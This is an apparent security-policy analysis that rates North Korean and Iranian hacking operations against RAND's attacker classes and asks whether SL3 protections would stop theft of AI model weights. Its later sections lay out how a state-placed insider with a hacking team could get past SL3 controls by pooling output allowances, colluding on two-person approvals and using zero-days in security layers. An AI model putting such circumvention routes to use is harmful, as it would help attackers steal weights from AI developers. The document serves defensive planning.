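The scheme adds to the case for OC4 mainly because of its scale. A single placement takes little skill, and a small fraud ring could manage it with one dishonest applicant and a helper. Anthropic reported in 2025 that some workers could not write basic code without help from its AI models, which suggests that the skill required has fallen. But running hundreds of placements, with helpers in several countries and protection from prosecution at home, takes an organisation that few criminal groups could sustain.

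The placements are also the best evidence that North Korea can recruit people abroad, which is part of what OC4 adds to OC3. North Korea has shown that it can find many helpers who look after laptops for money, but that is different from recruiting an engineer who knowingly betrays an employer. Whether a placed worker could get near the weights depends on the company's internal controls.

### Time, patience and technique

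In the February 2025 theft from Bybit, the attackers targeted an employee of Safe, which supplied Bybit's wallet software. They used that person's access to alter the software, so that Bybit's employees approved a transfer different from the one on their screens. Recorded Future describes "months of patient targeting" of a single system administrator, followed by more patience once the attackers were inside.

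To steal model weights, attackers would likewise have to find the few people whose access matters, reach them through a supplier if necessary, and avoid detection until the last step. The case proves that North Korean hackers can plan around one difficult target. But several months is within OC3's limit, and Recorded Future gives no detailed timeline or team size, so we can't conclude that they needed a year or 100 people.

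TraderTraitor also turned up in March 2026 at an Indian IT services company. The group had used fake job interviews to reach an infrastructure engineer, according to SC Media's *North Korean hackers target IT firm with macOS backdoors*. When targets ran a routine setup command on the files they received, their computers downloaded the attackers' code. Such engineers often hold credentials for many servers, sometimes including their clients'. An AI company's cloud engineers would be attractive targets for the same reason.

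North Korea also runs patient campaigns to spy rather than to make money. In a campaign Kaspersky calls Operation FlashHole, Lazarus spied on at least three South Korean organisations in construction, software and communications equipment. The attackers built separate websites for individual targets, with false CVs and portfolios, and used two tools that researchers had never described. One of their online accounts dated from September 2025, and the campaign continued a series of attacks that Kaspersky had first discovered that year. The campaign's length suggests the group can work to OC4's timescale, although the account's age doesn't show how long the attackers spent on one victim.

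The same campaign gives limited evidence of their technical level. One tool used ML-KEM-1024, an encryption method designed to withstand future quantum computers. Few attackers take this precaution, so it suggests care and up-to-date knowledge. But ML-KEM is a published American standard that any competent programmer can use, so its use is evidence of good professional work, not of methods years ahead of everyone else's.

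### State help and the gaps in the record

North Korea clearly gives its hackers some of the state resources in OC4's definition. They don't face arrest at home, their units have a permanent place in the army or the ruling party, and they can fail for months without going bankrupt. They can launder stolen money through a network that serves the whole state.

North Korea is probably much weaker at intercepting communications. Its internet connections run through China and Russia, and its telecoms companies carry almost no foreign traffic, so it has no obvious way to tap an American AI company's communications from its own territory. It could still hack a telecoms company abroad or ask a friendly government for help. The cases here include no example of either, but that is weak evidence that neither has happened, because a successful interception would be among the hardest operations to discover.

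Physical operations are another weak point. The US government concluded that North Korea used the nerve agent VX to kill Kim Jong-nam, Kim Jong Un's half-brother, at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017. But killing one man in a public hall is weak evidence that its agents could enter a guarded data centre, attach a device to a server and leave unnoticed. North Korean citizens would also find it unusually hard to live and work near an AI company in the United States. Locals could do the physical work instead, as they did for the laptop farms, but the known helpers plugged in equipment at home and did not break into anyone else's building.

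Secret expertise is the hardest gap to judge. Public reports describe techniques that researchers could analyze within days or weeks, and none of these requires knowledge far beyond the public state of the art. If North Korea had such knowledge, it would have good reason to save it for targets more important than cryptocurrency wallets. OC4 does not require secret expertise, so the lack of public evidence for it matters mainly for OC5.

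### Weighing OC3 against OC4

The number of incidents alone would place North Korea in OC3 or lower. WaterPlum infected at least 30,000 devices in more than 100 countries between about December 2025 and July 2026, and sent at least $10.7 million to North Korea, or about $360 per device. The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) describes a broadly similar campaign. Under RAND's definitions, attacks without a particular target usually belong in OC2, and a well-organised gang could run most of these attacks.

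The argument's weakness is that it treats what North Korea does most often as the best it can do. North Korea's units have to earn foreign currency, and cheap attacks on thousands of people are a sensible way to do so. But North Korea took 140 times as much from Bybit as WaterPlum is known to have sent home, by concentrating on that one company and its supplier, Safe. Financial motives don't lower an operation's class either, because RAND's definitions refer to capacity. The skills that got TraderTraitor into Safe would be just as useful against a company with valuable model weights.

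The case for OC4 therefore rests on North Korea's operations taken together. Criminals have matched its zero-day count and carried out supply-chain attacks like the ones on Axios and Mastra. It is much harder to name a criminal group that has done these things and also chained attacks through two software makers, placed workers in hundreds of companies, run long espionage campaigns and stolen more than a billion dollars in one operation. North Korea can use all of this experience against a new target if its separate units cooperate. WaterPlum shares people and infrastructure with the IT workers, which is some evidence that they do.

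North Korea's better standard operations most plausibly belong in the lower part of OC4. The country probably meets the tier's requirements for people, time and money, and has shown that it has the necessary infrastructure and people from several of the required professions. It gives its hackers legal cover and a way to place agents, but seems weak at interception and covert entry. A standard North Korean operation against an AI company would therefore probably be as dangerous as other OC4 operations if it worked over the network or through recruitment, but less dangerous if it tried to enter a data centre physically.

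This placement warrants only moderate confidence because no public source gives the team size or cost of a single North Korean operation, so the two most precise parts of RAND's definition remain untested. North Korea is more likely to be able to mount one OC4 operation than dozens a year, since the latter claim relies on the defector's budget figure. It is more likely still that OC3 is too low a ceiling. Any undiscovered operations could only raise the estimate. The placement covers North Korea's standard operations and doesn't address what it might achieve by putting its best people on one overriding target.

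## Which tier fits Iran's operations?

Most of what the public knows about Iran's hackers comes from attacks they wanted people to notice, such as spoiling food in supermarkets, wiping computers and publishing stolen emails. Someone stealing model weights would rather stay hidden, at least until the copy is complete, so Iran's quiet thefts are better evidence of its place on RAND's scale than its sabotage. As with North Korea, an operation points to OC4 only if OC3's reference team could not have carried it out.

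### The Guards, the Ministry and their contractors

Two parts of the Iranian state run most of its hacking: the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (the Guards), a military force separate from the regular army, and the Ministry of Intelligence and Security, a civilian agency. *Operation Epic Fury*, a guide by the security company Tenable, distinguishes the Guards' Intelligence Organization, which handles surveillance and counterintelligence, from their Cyber-Electronic Command, whose purpose is cyberwarfare.

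In November 2026, France accused the Command of sabotaging hundreds of commercial refrigerators. The National's *Inside Iran's cyber-hacking operations* (2026) reports that the US Treasury identifies the Command's head, Hamid Reza Lashgarian, as also a commander in the Quds Force, the Guards' foreign operations arm. Less is public about the Ministry's hackers, but the security company Anomali places APT34, a long-running espionage group, under the Ministry.

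| Unit or group | Works for | Also appears as | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahid Kaveh | The Guards' Cyber-Electronic Command | CyberAveng3rs, Cyber Isnaad Front | Sabotage of industrial equipment |
| Shahid Shoostari | The Guards' Cyber-Electronic Command | Emennet Pasargad | Hacks that intimidate or embarrass |
| Mabna Institute | The Guards and other Iranian clients | None; it is a company in Tehran | Theft of research and email |
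| APT34 | The Ministry of Intelligence | OilRig | Attacks on energy, government and finance |

CyberAveng3rs and Cyber Isnaad Front pose as independent activists. Such fronts make it hard to count Iran's teams, because a new name takes almost no effort to create. Orange Cyberdefense's *APT IRAN Group* describes one front, APT Iran, that became an established brand on 28 February 2026 and has ties to both the Guards and the Ministry. The National, citing the American cybersecurity agency CISA, lists APT Iran as another name for CyberAveng3rs, which would make it part of the Guards alone.

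The contractors' staff also overlaps with the state's. In one case, the Justice Department charged four Iranians over a multi-year campaign against the US Treasury, the State Department, defence contractors and other companies. One of the four also worked for a Guards electronic warfare and cyber defence unit during the conspiracy. A contractor may therefore be able to call on more help than its small staff suggests.

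The size of the units is unclear. DomainTools Investigations' *Iran's Intelligence Group 13* profiles one team inside Shahid Kaveh that combines espionage, industrial sabotage and psychological warfare. In 2021, Sky News reported on documents bearing the team's name that contained information about cargo ships, petrol stations and maritime communications. The documents suggest that the team studies targets well before it attacks them, but such research needs only a few people.

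### How they get in

American agencies described Iran's usual methods in June 2025, shortly after a ceasefire in its fighting with Israel and the United States. According to CISA (2025), Iranian hackers often choose targets because they are easy, looking for outdated software with known flaws or for accounts and devices with default or common passwords. NSA (2025), the American signals-intelligence agency, likewise described poorly secured networks and internet-connected devices as targets. At that time, CISA had seen no sign of a coordinated Iranian campaign in the United States.

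By April 2026 the FBI and CISA were warning of ongoing attacks on programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery (*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). In July the agencies added Schneider Electric and Siemens equipment to the known targets and explained how to find malicious changes in reusable blocks of code on Rockwell Automation controllers. Altering that code takes more knowledge than logging in with a default password, so some of the attackers have probably improved. But the controllers they attacked were connected directly to the internet, and no competent AI company would leave its weights on a server exposed in that way.

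The French attack worked in a similar way. On the night of 11 October 2026, the hackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 sites and forced their defrost settings to high temperatures. At least 15 fires broke out. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives ciblant la France menées par des acteurs iraniens* (2026) calls the attack unprecedented in scale and aggressiveness. But experts in The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* thought it looked easy, and the firm behind many of the units said that several were obsolete or ran outdated firmware. An attack can be both large and easy, because attackers who can break into one controller can repeat the method wherever they find the same model. The scale of this attack on weak targets is therefore poor evidence that the hackers could break into a well-defended one.

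France's attribution is reasonably firm. Martin (2026), in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*, says the French report came from a centre that brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the military's cyber command and two intelligence services. The centre cited servers that the Shahid Kaveh unit had used before, a familiar pattern of intrusion, traces of Farsi and claims on the unit's news outlet. An impostor could easily plant traces of Farsi, but would find it harder to reuse the unit's servers. Iran has not acknowledged responsibility.

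None of these methods helps much in distinguishing OC3 from OC4. The table compares RAND's feasibility scores for the methods Iran is known to use with those for zero-days.

| Attack vector | OC3 score | OC4 score | Iran's record in the cases here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws that already have a patch | 4 | 5 | A usual method, according to CISA |
| Social engineering | 5 | 5 | Phishing of professors |
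| Guessing or cracking passwords | 3 | 3 | Attacks on companies and agencies |
| Finding and using individual zero-days | 4 | 5 | No example |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 | No example |

Iran's familiar methods score the same for both classes or differ by one point. Access to zero-days at scale differs by two points, so evidence that Iran has it would support placing Iran in OC4 much more strongly.

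The lack of an example is weak evidence that Iran has no zero-days. Agencies write advisories to tell defenders what to fix, so they concentrate on known flaws and bad passwords. A group that can get in with a default password also has no reason to use a zero-day. Anomali expected APT34 to exploit a particular flaw in 2026, but that was a forecast rather than an observed attack, and the flaw already had a public catalogue number.

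Supply-chain attacks are also hard to find in these cases, although two come close. France blames Shahid Shoostari for breaking into a French video-display company in July 2024, before the Paris Olympics. Such a company could give an attacker a way to reach its customers' screens. A November 2023 campaign targeted controllers made by Unitronics, an Israeli manufacturer, but it attacked devices that customers had left exposed, which is much easier than tampering with them before delivery. Neither case compares with North Korea's chain of attacks through two software makers.

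### Sabotage and theft need different things

Officials and security companies blame Iran for a long list of disruptive attacks, but with varying certainty.

| Attack | What happened | Who links it to Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco, 2012 | Malware wiped tens of thousands of computers | Widely attributed |
| Charlie Hebdo, 2023 | Hackers broke into the magazine's online shop | French government |
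| Stryker, March 2026 | The group Handala wiped company computers | Anomali |
| Israeli food plant, spring 2026 | Hackers infected computers and took over printers and cameras | Profero, an incident-response firm |
| US military shops, summer 2026 | Refrigerators warmed up overnight and food spoiled | US officials' suspicion, without a formal finding |
| French refrigerators, October 2026 | Hackers changed the temperature at about 700 sites | French government |

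The attack on Stryker is the most relevant to theft. Anomali says it affected 200,000 devices and calls it the largest destructive cyber operation of the war. To wipe computers across a company, an attacker usually needs control over the systems that administer them, and can use the same control to read files. So the attack suggests that an Iranian group can get deep into a large corporate network.

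But a wiper has to work only once, and the attackers don't need to stay hidden after it runs. Someone stealing weights has to find the few servers that hold them, get past their extra protections and move terabytes of data without raising an alarm. The attack on the food plant was no more similar to weight theft. According to Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026), the hackers printed threatening messages on office printers and used footage from the plant's cameras in a propaganda video.

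Destroying a data centre would not show that a state can steal model weights either. A missile or wiper malware could eliminate the copies stored there without giving the attacker one.

### The Mabna Institute's thefts, step by step

Iran's best-documented campaign of theft is much quieter. In August 2026, American prosecutors charged 17 members of the Mabna Institute, nine of whom already faced charges from 2018. The Justice Department's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026) sets out what they allegedly did. No court has tested the allegations. The university campaign, which prosecutors say Mabna ran for the Guards, had several steps:

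1. Members drew up lists of targets and studied the victims' computer networks.
2. They wrote spearphishing messages, which are emails tailored to trick a particular recipient. Over the campaign they targeted more than 100,000 professors' accounts.
3. They tracked which messages had worked and exchanged the stolen login details. They got into about 8,000 accounts at 322 universities, 144 of them American.
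4. They logged in as the professors and copied journals, dissertations, electronic books and other research.
5. They moved at least 31.5 terabytes to servers they controlled outside the United States.
6. Besides supplying the government, they sold the material in Iran through two websites. One of the sites also let customers enter university libraries through the professors' accounts.

Mabna also attacked at least 53 companies and five American government agencies. Some members used password spraying, trying a few common passwords on many accounts, and then copied employees' mailboxes. Several defendants also allegedly took part in hacking HBO, and prosecutors separately accused one of them of trying to extort about $6 million in Bitcoin.

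Mabna stole 31.5 terabytes, which is in or above the size range of a large model's weights, but this averages only about 4 gigabytes per account and 100 gigabytes per university, over several years. University libraries also expect professors to download articles. The case shows that Mabna could store and organise terabytes of stolen data, but not that it could take them from one closely watched server.

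Which tier Mabna's labour matches depends on whether the campaign counts as one operation. If all 17 defendants had worked full time from 2013 to 2017, they would have put in 85 person-years. OC4's reference team puts in 100, while OC3's puts in about five if "several months" means six. Counted as one operation, then, Mabna was close to OC4. But divided among 322 universities, 85 person-years is about three months each, and less if the companies are counted too. That is nearer to OC2's single professional working for several weeks. The per-target comparison is more useful to an AI company, which needs to know how much effort Iran can put into one difficult target.

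The campaign is better evidence of patience. It ran from about 2013 until at least December 2017, far longer than OC4's one-year timeframe. The Justice Department doesn't say how long the hackers kept any one account before its owner or university noticed, so we can't tell how well they hid. They may have kept going by replacing the accounts they lost.

The case also shows how legal cover helps attackers. The United States is offering up to $10 million for information that leads it to five of the defendants, so it evidently can't just arrest them. A criminal gang in a country that cooperates with American police could hardly have kept an office and a list of government clients for years.

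### People inside American companies

In February 2026, prosecutors charged three engineers in California with stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) identifies all three as Iranian nationals. Samaneh Ghandali worked at Google as a hardware engineer and her sister Soroor as an intern before both joined another company. Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, applied to Google several times but never got a job there.

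Prosecutors allege that the defendants moved confidential files to personal storage, to work devices at each other's employers and to Iran. According to San Jose Inside's *Three Iranians Charged with Stealing Trade Secrets from Google*, the files included secrets about processor security and cryptography. Both subjects matter for protecting weights because RAND's SL4 moves critical protections into hardware. But the secrets reportedly concerned Google's phone processors, and an AI company's servers use different chips.

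The charges do not establish that the Iranian state was involved. The Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* lists conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and obstruction of justice, but not economic espionage, the separate American offence for theft meant to benefit a foreign government. The engineers may have acted for themselves. Khosravi's applications to Google are not evidence of candidate placement, because many engineers apply there more than once.

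The alleged theft would fit OC3, which covers insiders, even without a government behind it. To demonstrate an OC4 skill, Iran would have to find insiders, recruit or coerce them, and tell them what to take. It has some means of doing so. The Quds Force works abroad and is linked to the Cyber-Electronic Command through Lashgarian, and the state could put pressure on an engineer's relatives in Iran. Whether Iran has used these means against an AI company is unknown.

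Treating Iranian nationality itself as a warning sign would be a mistake. Many Iranian engineers live abroad because they dislike the government, and a company that distrusted all of them would still miss an insider of another nationality. RAND's measures against insiders limit what any employee can copy, regardless of nationality.

### What the war changed

After the short fighting of June 2025, a much larger war between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. The American campaign was called Operation Epic Fury. A strike early in the war killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Israel had planned it partly with hacked cameras in Tehran, according to press reports that SpaceWar cites. It is unclear how many hackers, offices or computers Iran lost, so the damage to its cyber units can't be reliably estimated.

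The units were certainly able to keep working. The Straits Times lists alleged attacks on the Los Angeles transit system in March, American water treatment plants in July and ships bound for the United States in August. After the French attack, a second wave hit more than 100 establishments across Europe. Anomali updated its files on more than 25 Iranian groups over five days in April, though that number partly reflects its analysts' workload.

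More attacks do not necessarily mean more skill. A country at war has new reasons to use abilities it already had, and its hackers have less reason to hide. They may also have less time for a long theft if commanders want immediate results. AFP's *'Digital fog of war' around Iranian cyberattacks* (2026) describes public groups claiming many attacks while more advanced hackers work out of sight. If that is right, the attacks that reach the news are a biased sample of what Iran can do.

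Experts disagree about how good Iran is at offensive cyber operations. Messing, an expert quoted by SpaceWar, places it among the top five or seven countries, alongside Russia, China and North Korea. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, says that experts once considered Iran less sophisticated than those three but think it is learning quickly. Yossi Karadi, the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, also believes that Iran is learning from the last war. He has good access to evidence, but his job is also to prepare for a stronger enemy.

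The war has affected Iran's willingness to attack more clearly than its skill, and RAND's scores reflect both. A government already at war with the United States has less to lose from being caught, so Iran may now accept an operation it would have considered too provocative in 2024.

### OC3, OC4 or a split?

The case for OC3 is that a capable criminal group could use Iran's known methods. Phishing, password spraying and exploiting old software flaws do not require a state's resources, and criminals also wipe networks and extort their victims. France and the United States have described Iran's operations in detail, so the case does not rest only on a lack of evidence for more advanced methods.

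But most of the evidence comes from two kinds of work where simple methods are enough. Sabotage units want visible damage, which they can get from weak targets, and Mabna wanted large amounts of research that universities did not guard closely. Neither had much reason to use its best techniques. Other teams in Iran's intelligence services work to get into foreign governments' networks and stay there, and the public knows least about them. RAND places "many" foreign intelligence agencies in OC4, so some Iranian teams could plausibly belong there.

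Rating Iran's units separately fits the evidence better than giving the country a single tier. Shahid Kaveh's attacks on exposed controllers look like OC2 or OC3, because they exploit whatever systems are vulnerable. Mabna's technique fits OC3, although its persistence and state protection exceed that tier. The better espionage teams of the Guards and the Ministry could plausibly reach OC4, but the cases here offer little direct evidence of this.

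Comparing attack vectors separately gives a similar result. Iran resembles OC4 in legal cover, patience and access to a foreign operations service, but looks more like OC3 in zero-days and supply-chain attacks. Its tier for interception is uncertain. The 2011 DigiNotar break-in exposed Iranians' Google accounts, but even if the state was responsible, spying on users inside Iran is much easier than intercepting an American company's traffic.

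Iran's standard operations therefore fit best in the upper part of OC3, and its strongest teams probably reach the lower part of OC4. Confidence in this placement is low. Finding one long, quiet intrusion into a well-defended company would move Iran's better operations firmly into OC4. A company that treats OC3 as Iran's limit would be taking a risk.

### Iran compared with North Korea

| Part of the test | North Korea | Iran |
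|---|---|---|
| People | Perhaps thousands of staff, with few elite developers | Size unclear; prosecutors charged 17 people in the Mabna case |
| Time | Espionage campaigns lasting months; time spent on any one victim unclear | Years, but spread over hundreds of victims |
| Money | Billions of dollars in stolen cryptocurrency | No comparable income in these cases |
| Zero-days | Five in Google's count for 2024 | None in these cases |
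| Supply-chain attacks | Several, including one through two software makers | No close equivalent in these cases |
| Access through people | Workers under false identities in hundreds of companies | Engineers with real jobs; no proof that the state directed them |
| Standard operations | Lower OC4, moderate confidence | Upper OC3, sometimes lower OC4, low confidence |

North Korea ranks higher mainly because its hackers have succeeded against difficult targets. They reached Bybit through a supplier and have tampered with software that AI companies use. Iran's hackers have caused more visible damage, but mostly to victims with weak defences. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because victims and investigators can see when North Korea has stolen cryptocurrency, while a government or company that loses documents to an Iranian spy may never find out.

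Iran may have an advantage over North Korea with insiders. North Korea's remote workers use false identities, so an employer can expose them by insisting on meeting in person. An engineer with a real name and degree and a legitimate job would pass that check. If Iran recruited one who already worked near the weights, its weaker hacking record would matter much less.

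## Would security built against non-state attackers stop them?

RAND designed SL3 as a defense against criminal groups and insiders (OC3), and SL4 against standard state operations (OC4). North Korea's better operations probably belong in OC4, and Iran's usual ones near the top of OC3. A company that stops at SL3 has therefore planned for attackers about as capable as Iran usually is, but weaker than North Korea at its best. How much this matters depends on which attack methods improve between OC3 and OC4, and whether the two states use them.

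### What improves between OC3 and OC4

Of the 38 feasibility scores that Nevo and colleagues published, 14 are the same for a strong criminal group (OC3) and a standard state operation (OC4). The state operation scores one point higher on 18 and two points higher on six. It is therefore better at most things, but usually by a small margin.

The margin is small for many of the most common methods. Social engineering scores 5 for both classes. Bribery, extortion and leaving an infected USB stick where an employee will find it all score 4 for both. The score rises only from 4 to 5 for finding and using individual zero-days, and for tampering with outside code that a company builds into its own. An SL3 company has to withstand all of these methods from criminals anyway.

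Eight vectors score 1 for OC3, a chance of up to 20 percent, and more than 1 for OC4. Three of them rise to 3, a chance of 40 to 60 percent:

- candidate placement
- organisational leverage, in which the attacker gains financial or legal influence over the company, for example as an investor, and uses it to get access
- evasion of physical access control, which means defeating the cameras, alarms and electronic locks that protect a building

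The other five rise to 2: backdoors in the access control system, side-channel attacks, breaking into tamper-resistant hardware, armed break-ins, and model extraction (working out a model's weights from its answers).

RAND's report gives inconsistent counts of the attack vectors that separate states from other attackers. The summary gives "about a dozen", and a later chapter counts eight that are infeasible up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Counting from the scores gives nine, because the score for a military takeover rises from 1 to 2 at OC5. Only eight of the nine bear on the choice between SL3 and SL4. The scores for these eight are among the least certain, since six of them are in the categories on which the experts' opinions varied most.

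Three more vectors rise by two points from higher starting scores. Direct access to zero-days at scale and eavesdropping both go from 2 to 4, and finding a less secure copy of the data goes from 3 to 5. A team of 100 with a year to search is presumably more likely to find a copy the defender has forgotten than ten people with a few months. SL3 already deals with much of this danger by keeping the weights in a few centrally managed places, where employees can't simply make another copy.

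### The attacks each state is known for

The table sets these scores beside the two states' records. "None" means that the cases described so far include no example.

| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate placement | 1 | 3 | Workers under false identities in hundreds of companies | No proven case |
| Organisational leverage | 1 | 3 | None | None |
| Evasion of physical access control | 1 | 3 | None | Took over cameras at a food plant, but not to get in |
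| Backdoors in access control | 1 | 2 | None, though it has put backdoors in other software | None |
| Model extraction, side channels, secure hardware, armed break-in | 1 | 2 | None | None |
| Zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 | No sign of a large stock | None |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 | 4 | None | Possibly the DigiNotar case, against users in Iran |
| Less secure copies of data | 3 | 5 | None | None |
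| Individual zero-days | 4 | 5 | Five in Google's count for 2024 | None |
| Outside code built into the company's own | 4 | 5 | Axios and Mastra | None |
| Bribes and cooperation | 4 | 4 | Paid helpers who ran laptop farms | No proof that the state recruited the engineers charged in California |
| Password guessing and cracking | 3 | 3 | The Sony hack, which the US government blames on North Korea | Attacks on companies and agencies |
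| Social engineering | 5 | 5 | Fake job interviews | Phishing of professors |

There is no clear example of Iran using any of the eight vectors. Its takeover of the food plant's cameras only partly matches evading physical access control. RAND's examples of that vector include hacktivists who gained access to hundreds of thousands of Verkada security cameras, so non-state attackers can get into cameras too. Using them to get people into a guarded building unnoticed is harder.

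North Korea has a strong record in one of the eight vectors, candidate placement. This is its best-documented strength, and Nevo and colleagues rate it infeasible for every non-state attacker. Criminals use most of North Korea's other known methods, such as fake interviews and poisoned software packages, almost as well.

The empty cells are weak evidence because victims seldom notice a wiretap or a side-channel attack. By contrast, an employer who discovers a worker's false identity can give the police a name, a laptop and a payroll record.

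### Why the scores aren't odds of beating SL3

The table's scores are for attacks on a company at SL1. They give a strong criminal group a better than 80 percent chance of tricking its way in, but that figure does not apply to a company at SL3, for which no equivalent scores exist.

An attack that nearly always works at SL1 may often fail against the much stronger defenses at SL3. At SL1, an IT team may take two weeks to install a software update, or a month in difficult cases. At SL3, RAND expects critical security updates within two days on personal devices and within seven on production systems. A company at SL3 also enforces its rules through code where it can, for instance by disabling links in emails from outside and blocking unapproved USB devices.

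The gap between two attackers can also change with the target. In an invented example, a criminal group succeeds 82 percent of the time against an SL1 company and a state team succeeds 99 percent of the time, so both score 5. Against better defences, their rates might fall to 10 and 40 percent, which would make the state team four times as likely to succeed. Attackers of unequal skill can therefore get the same score when the target is so weak that almost anyone can break in. Better defences could also shrink the gap, because someone outside a locked room with no network connection can't read its contents, whoever they work for.

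The scores for beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, apply better to SL3. Most of the others mainly show where a state has an advantage over criminals, but not how large that advantage is against SL3.

RAND's claim that SL3 can "likely thwart" OC3 is therefore a judgement by its authors and experts about a whole set of measures, and no calculation from the scores can confirm it. Following a particular attack through those measures is a more useful way to judge whether SL3 would stop North Korea.

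### A placed worker meets SL3

RAND's idea of candidate placement is more ambitious than a North Korean worker getting a remote engineering job under a stolen identity at a company that fully meets SL3. In candidate placement, the attacker trains people before they apply and helps them become strong candidates for sensitive jobs. This is expensive, but the same training can work for many companies because they tend to look for similar qualities. North Korea's known workers mostly earned wages, so the number of them isn't proof that the country could place someone close to a model's weights.

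Nevo also told Rodriguez and Harris that placing an insider was a method for well-resourced organisations, and that it would be hard to tell how common it was. A small fraud ring might get one dishonest applicant hired somewhere, so the low score for OC3 makes more sense as an estimate of the chance that a criminal group could place someone in a job that would help it steal weights.

This route may also be less exclusive to states than the scores indicate. In a 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. But they were rating the theft of research know-how, which an employee can give away in conversation. An employee can't pass on terabytes of weights that way, so the newer ratings don't overturn the older ones.

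At the SL3 company, the worker would first face an insider-threat programme. It includes background checks for all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. A check on a stolen identity may return the real owner's clean record, so its effectiveness depends on whether the company confirms that the applicant is the person in the record.

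Colleagues may be a better defence. SL3 includes training in recognising and reporting suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on convicted employees who had taken data. In almost 40 percent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. But colleagues knew those employees, and they would have less to notice about a remote worker who seldom turns on a camera.

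The next obstacle is that most jobs at the company would not bring the worker near the weights. RAND suggests limits on how many people may use the more flexible kinds of access:

| Kind of access at SL3 | Maximum number of people |
|---|---|
| Running any code on the weights, with a limit on the output | 100 |
| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 |
| Making copies of the weights | 20 |

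Even these people can't freely copy the file. They can run code that the security team has already reviewed, or write their own code on a server that limits how much data can leave. For unrestricted access, they must use a computer with no outside connection, in a place where nobody may bring in or take out storage devices. A worker abroad who remotely controls a laptop in someone's spare room could not use that computer.

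Making a full copy of the weights, for example to set up a new data centre, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect. The company also manually reviews a sample of its employees' interactions with the weights and runs automatic checks for unusual traffic.

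The output limit would greatly slow a lone worker. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher may take out 1 gigabyte a month. A worker using the whole allowance would need about 83 years to steal a 1-terabyte model. Taking a compressed version would be faster, since a model can still work reasonably well with 4 bits per weight. If the original used 16 bits, the theft would take about 21 years.

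RAND advises companies to leave a larger margin, because a thief may find part of the model useful or discover better ways to shrink it. It suggests assuming that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file. On that assumption, the worker would still need more than eight years. By then the model would probably be obsolete, though a model that could help someone build a weapon might still be dangerous.

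However, the figures in RAND's examples are inconsistent. RAND also suggests keeping the total output of such a server below 1 percent of the weights a year. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 10 gigabytes a year across all users, but a single researcher with the monthly allowance could take 12 gigabytes a year. RAND gives 50 accounts as a possible limit, and their allowances would add up to 600 gigabytes a year. Someone who controlled all 50 could copy out the full model in 20 months and the 4-bit version in five.

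This difference matters when a worker has outside help. A per-person limit restrains a lone thief but is a weak defence against a team that has taken over many accounts. A cap on the total restrains both, so this stricter limit is much safer.

### Fifty trusted employees

Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a simple calculation to explain why RAND limits the number of people with access, even at a company that trusts its staff. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights in full, and the head of the company is 98 percent sure that each of them would not steal them. The chance that none of the 50 does so is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent (Nevo rounded it to 37), so the chance of at least one leak is almost two in three.

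The result depends heavily on both numbers.

| People with full access | Trust in each person | Chance that nobody leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98 percent | 90 percent |
| 20 | 98 percent | 67 percent |
| 50 | 98 percent | 36 percent |
| 100 | 98 percent | 13 percent |
| 50 | 99.8 percent | 90 percent |

If a company is 98 percent confident in each person it trusts with the weights, it can give full access to only five people and still have a 90 percent chance of no leak. In 2024, Nevo said that hundreds of people still had access to the weights even at the companies he thought were taking security most seriously.

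The calculation assumes that employees act independently, although one recruiter might approach several of them or one grievance might spread through a team. The 98 percent is also an assumption, since nobody has measured how many researchers would steal a model. Nevo thought it generous, because an attacker might bribe or extort employees, or appeal to their beliefs.

The two-in-three chance applies to people with full read access, which SL3 takes away from almost everyone. A disloyal person who can only ask reviewed questions or take data out slowly may be unable to steal the model. The figure therefore supports using SL3's restricted interfaces, but it is the wrong number for the risk that remains once a company has them.

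If a state placed one of the 50 at the company to steal the weights, someone will almost certainly try, however loyal the other 49 are. Choosing employees carefully still helps, but the company has to assume that it will sometimes choose wrongly.

### An insider with a state behind him

RAND counts insiders and skilled criminal groups as separate attackers within OC3. A worker placed by a state can have both an insider's access and a hacking team's support.

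The worker could tell the team which security products the company uses, and the team could look for a zero-day in one of them. The worker could then run the attack from inside the network, so the team wouldn't have to break in. With access to colleagues' accounts, the team could combine their output allowances. A second placed worker could approve a harmful code change written by the first, satisfying SL3's rule that two people must agree.

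No public case shows North Korea doing all this to an AI company. But some members of its hacking group WaterPlum are also IT workers, so the people who would have to cooperate are already in contact.

SL3 also depends partly on fear of punishment. RAND recommends warning employees that the company monitors their use of the weights, and suggests telling them that it will aggressively prosecute any tampering. These warnings would deter an engineer with a career and a home in California much more than they would deter someone in another country who uses a false name and works for a government that approves of the theft.

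SL3 is also weak against this combination because it has only two independent layers of security, which RAND defines as layers that should each hold even if all the others fail. If the placed worker's job gets the team past one, only one remains. Google counted five North Korean zero-days in 2024, so the team could plausibly find a flaw in that layer too, though any zero-days it has may not work there.

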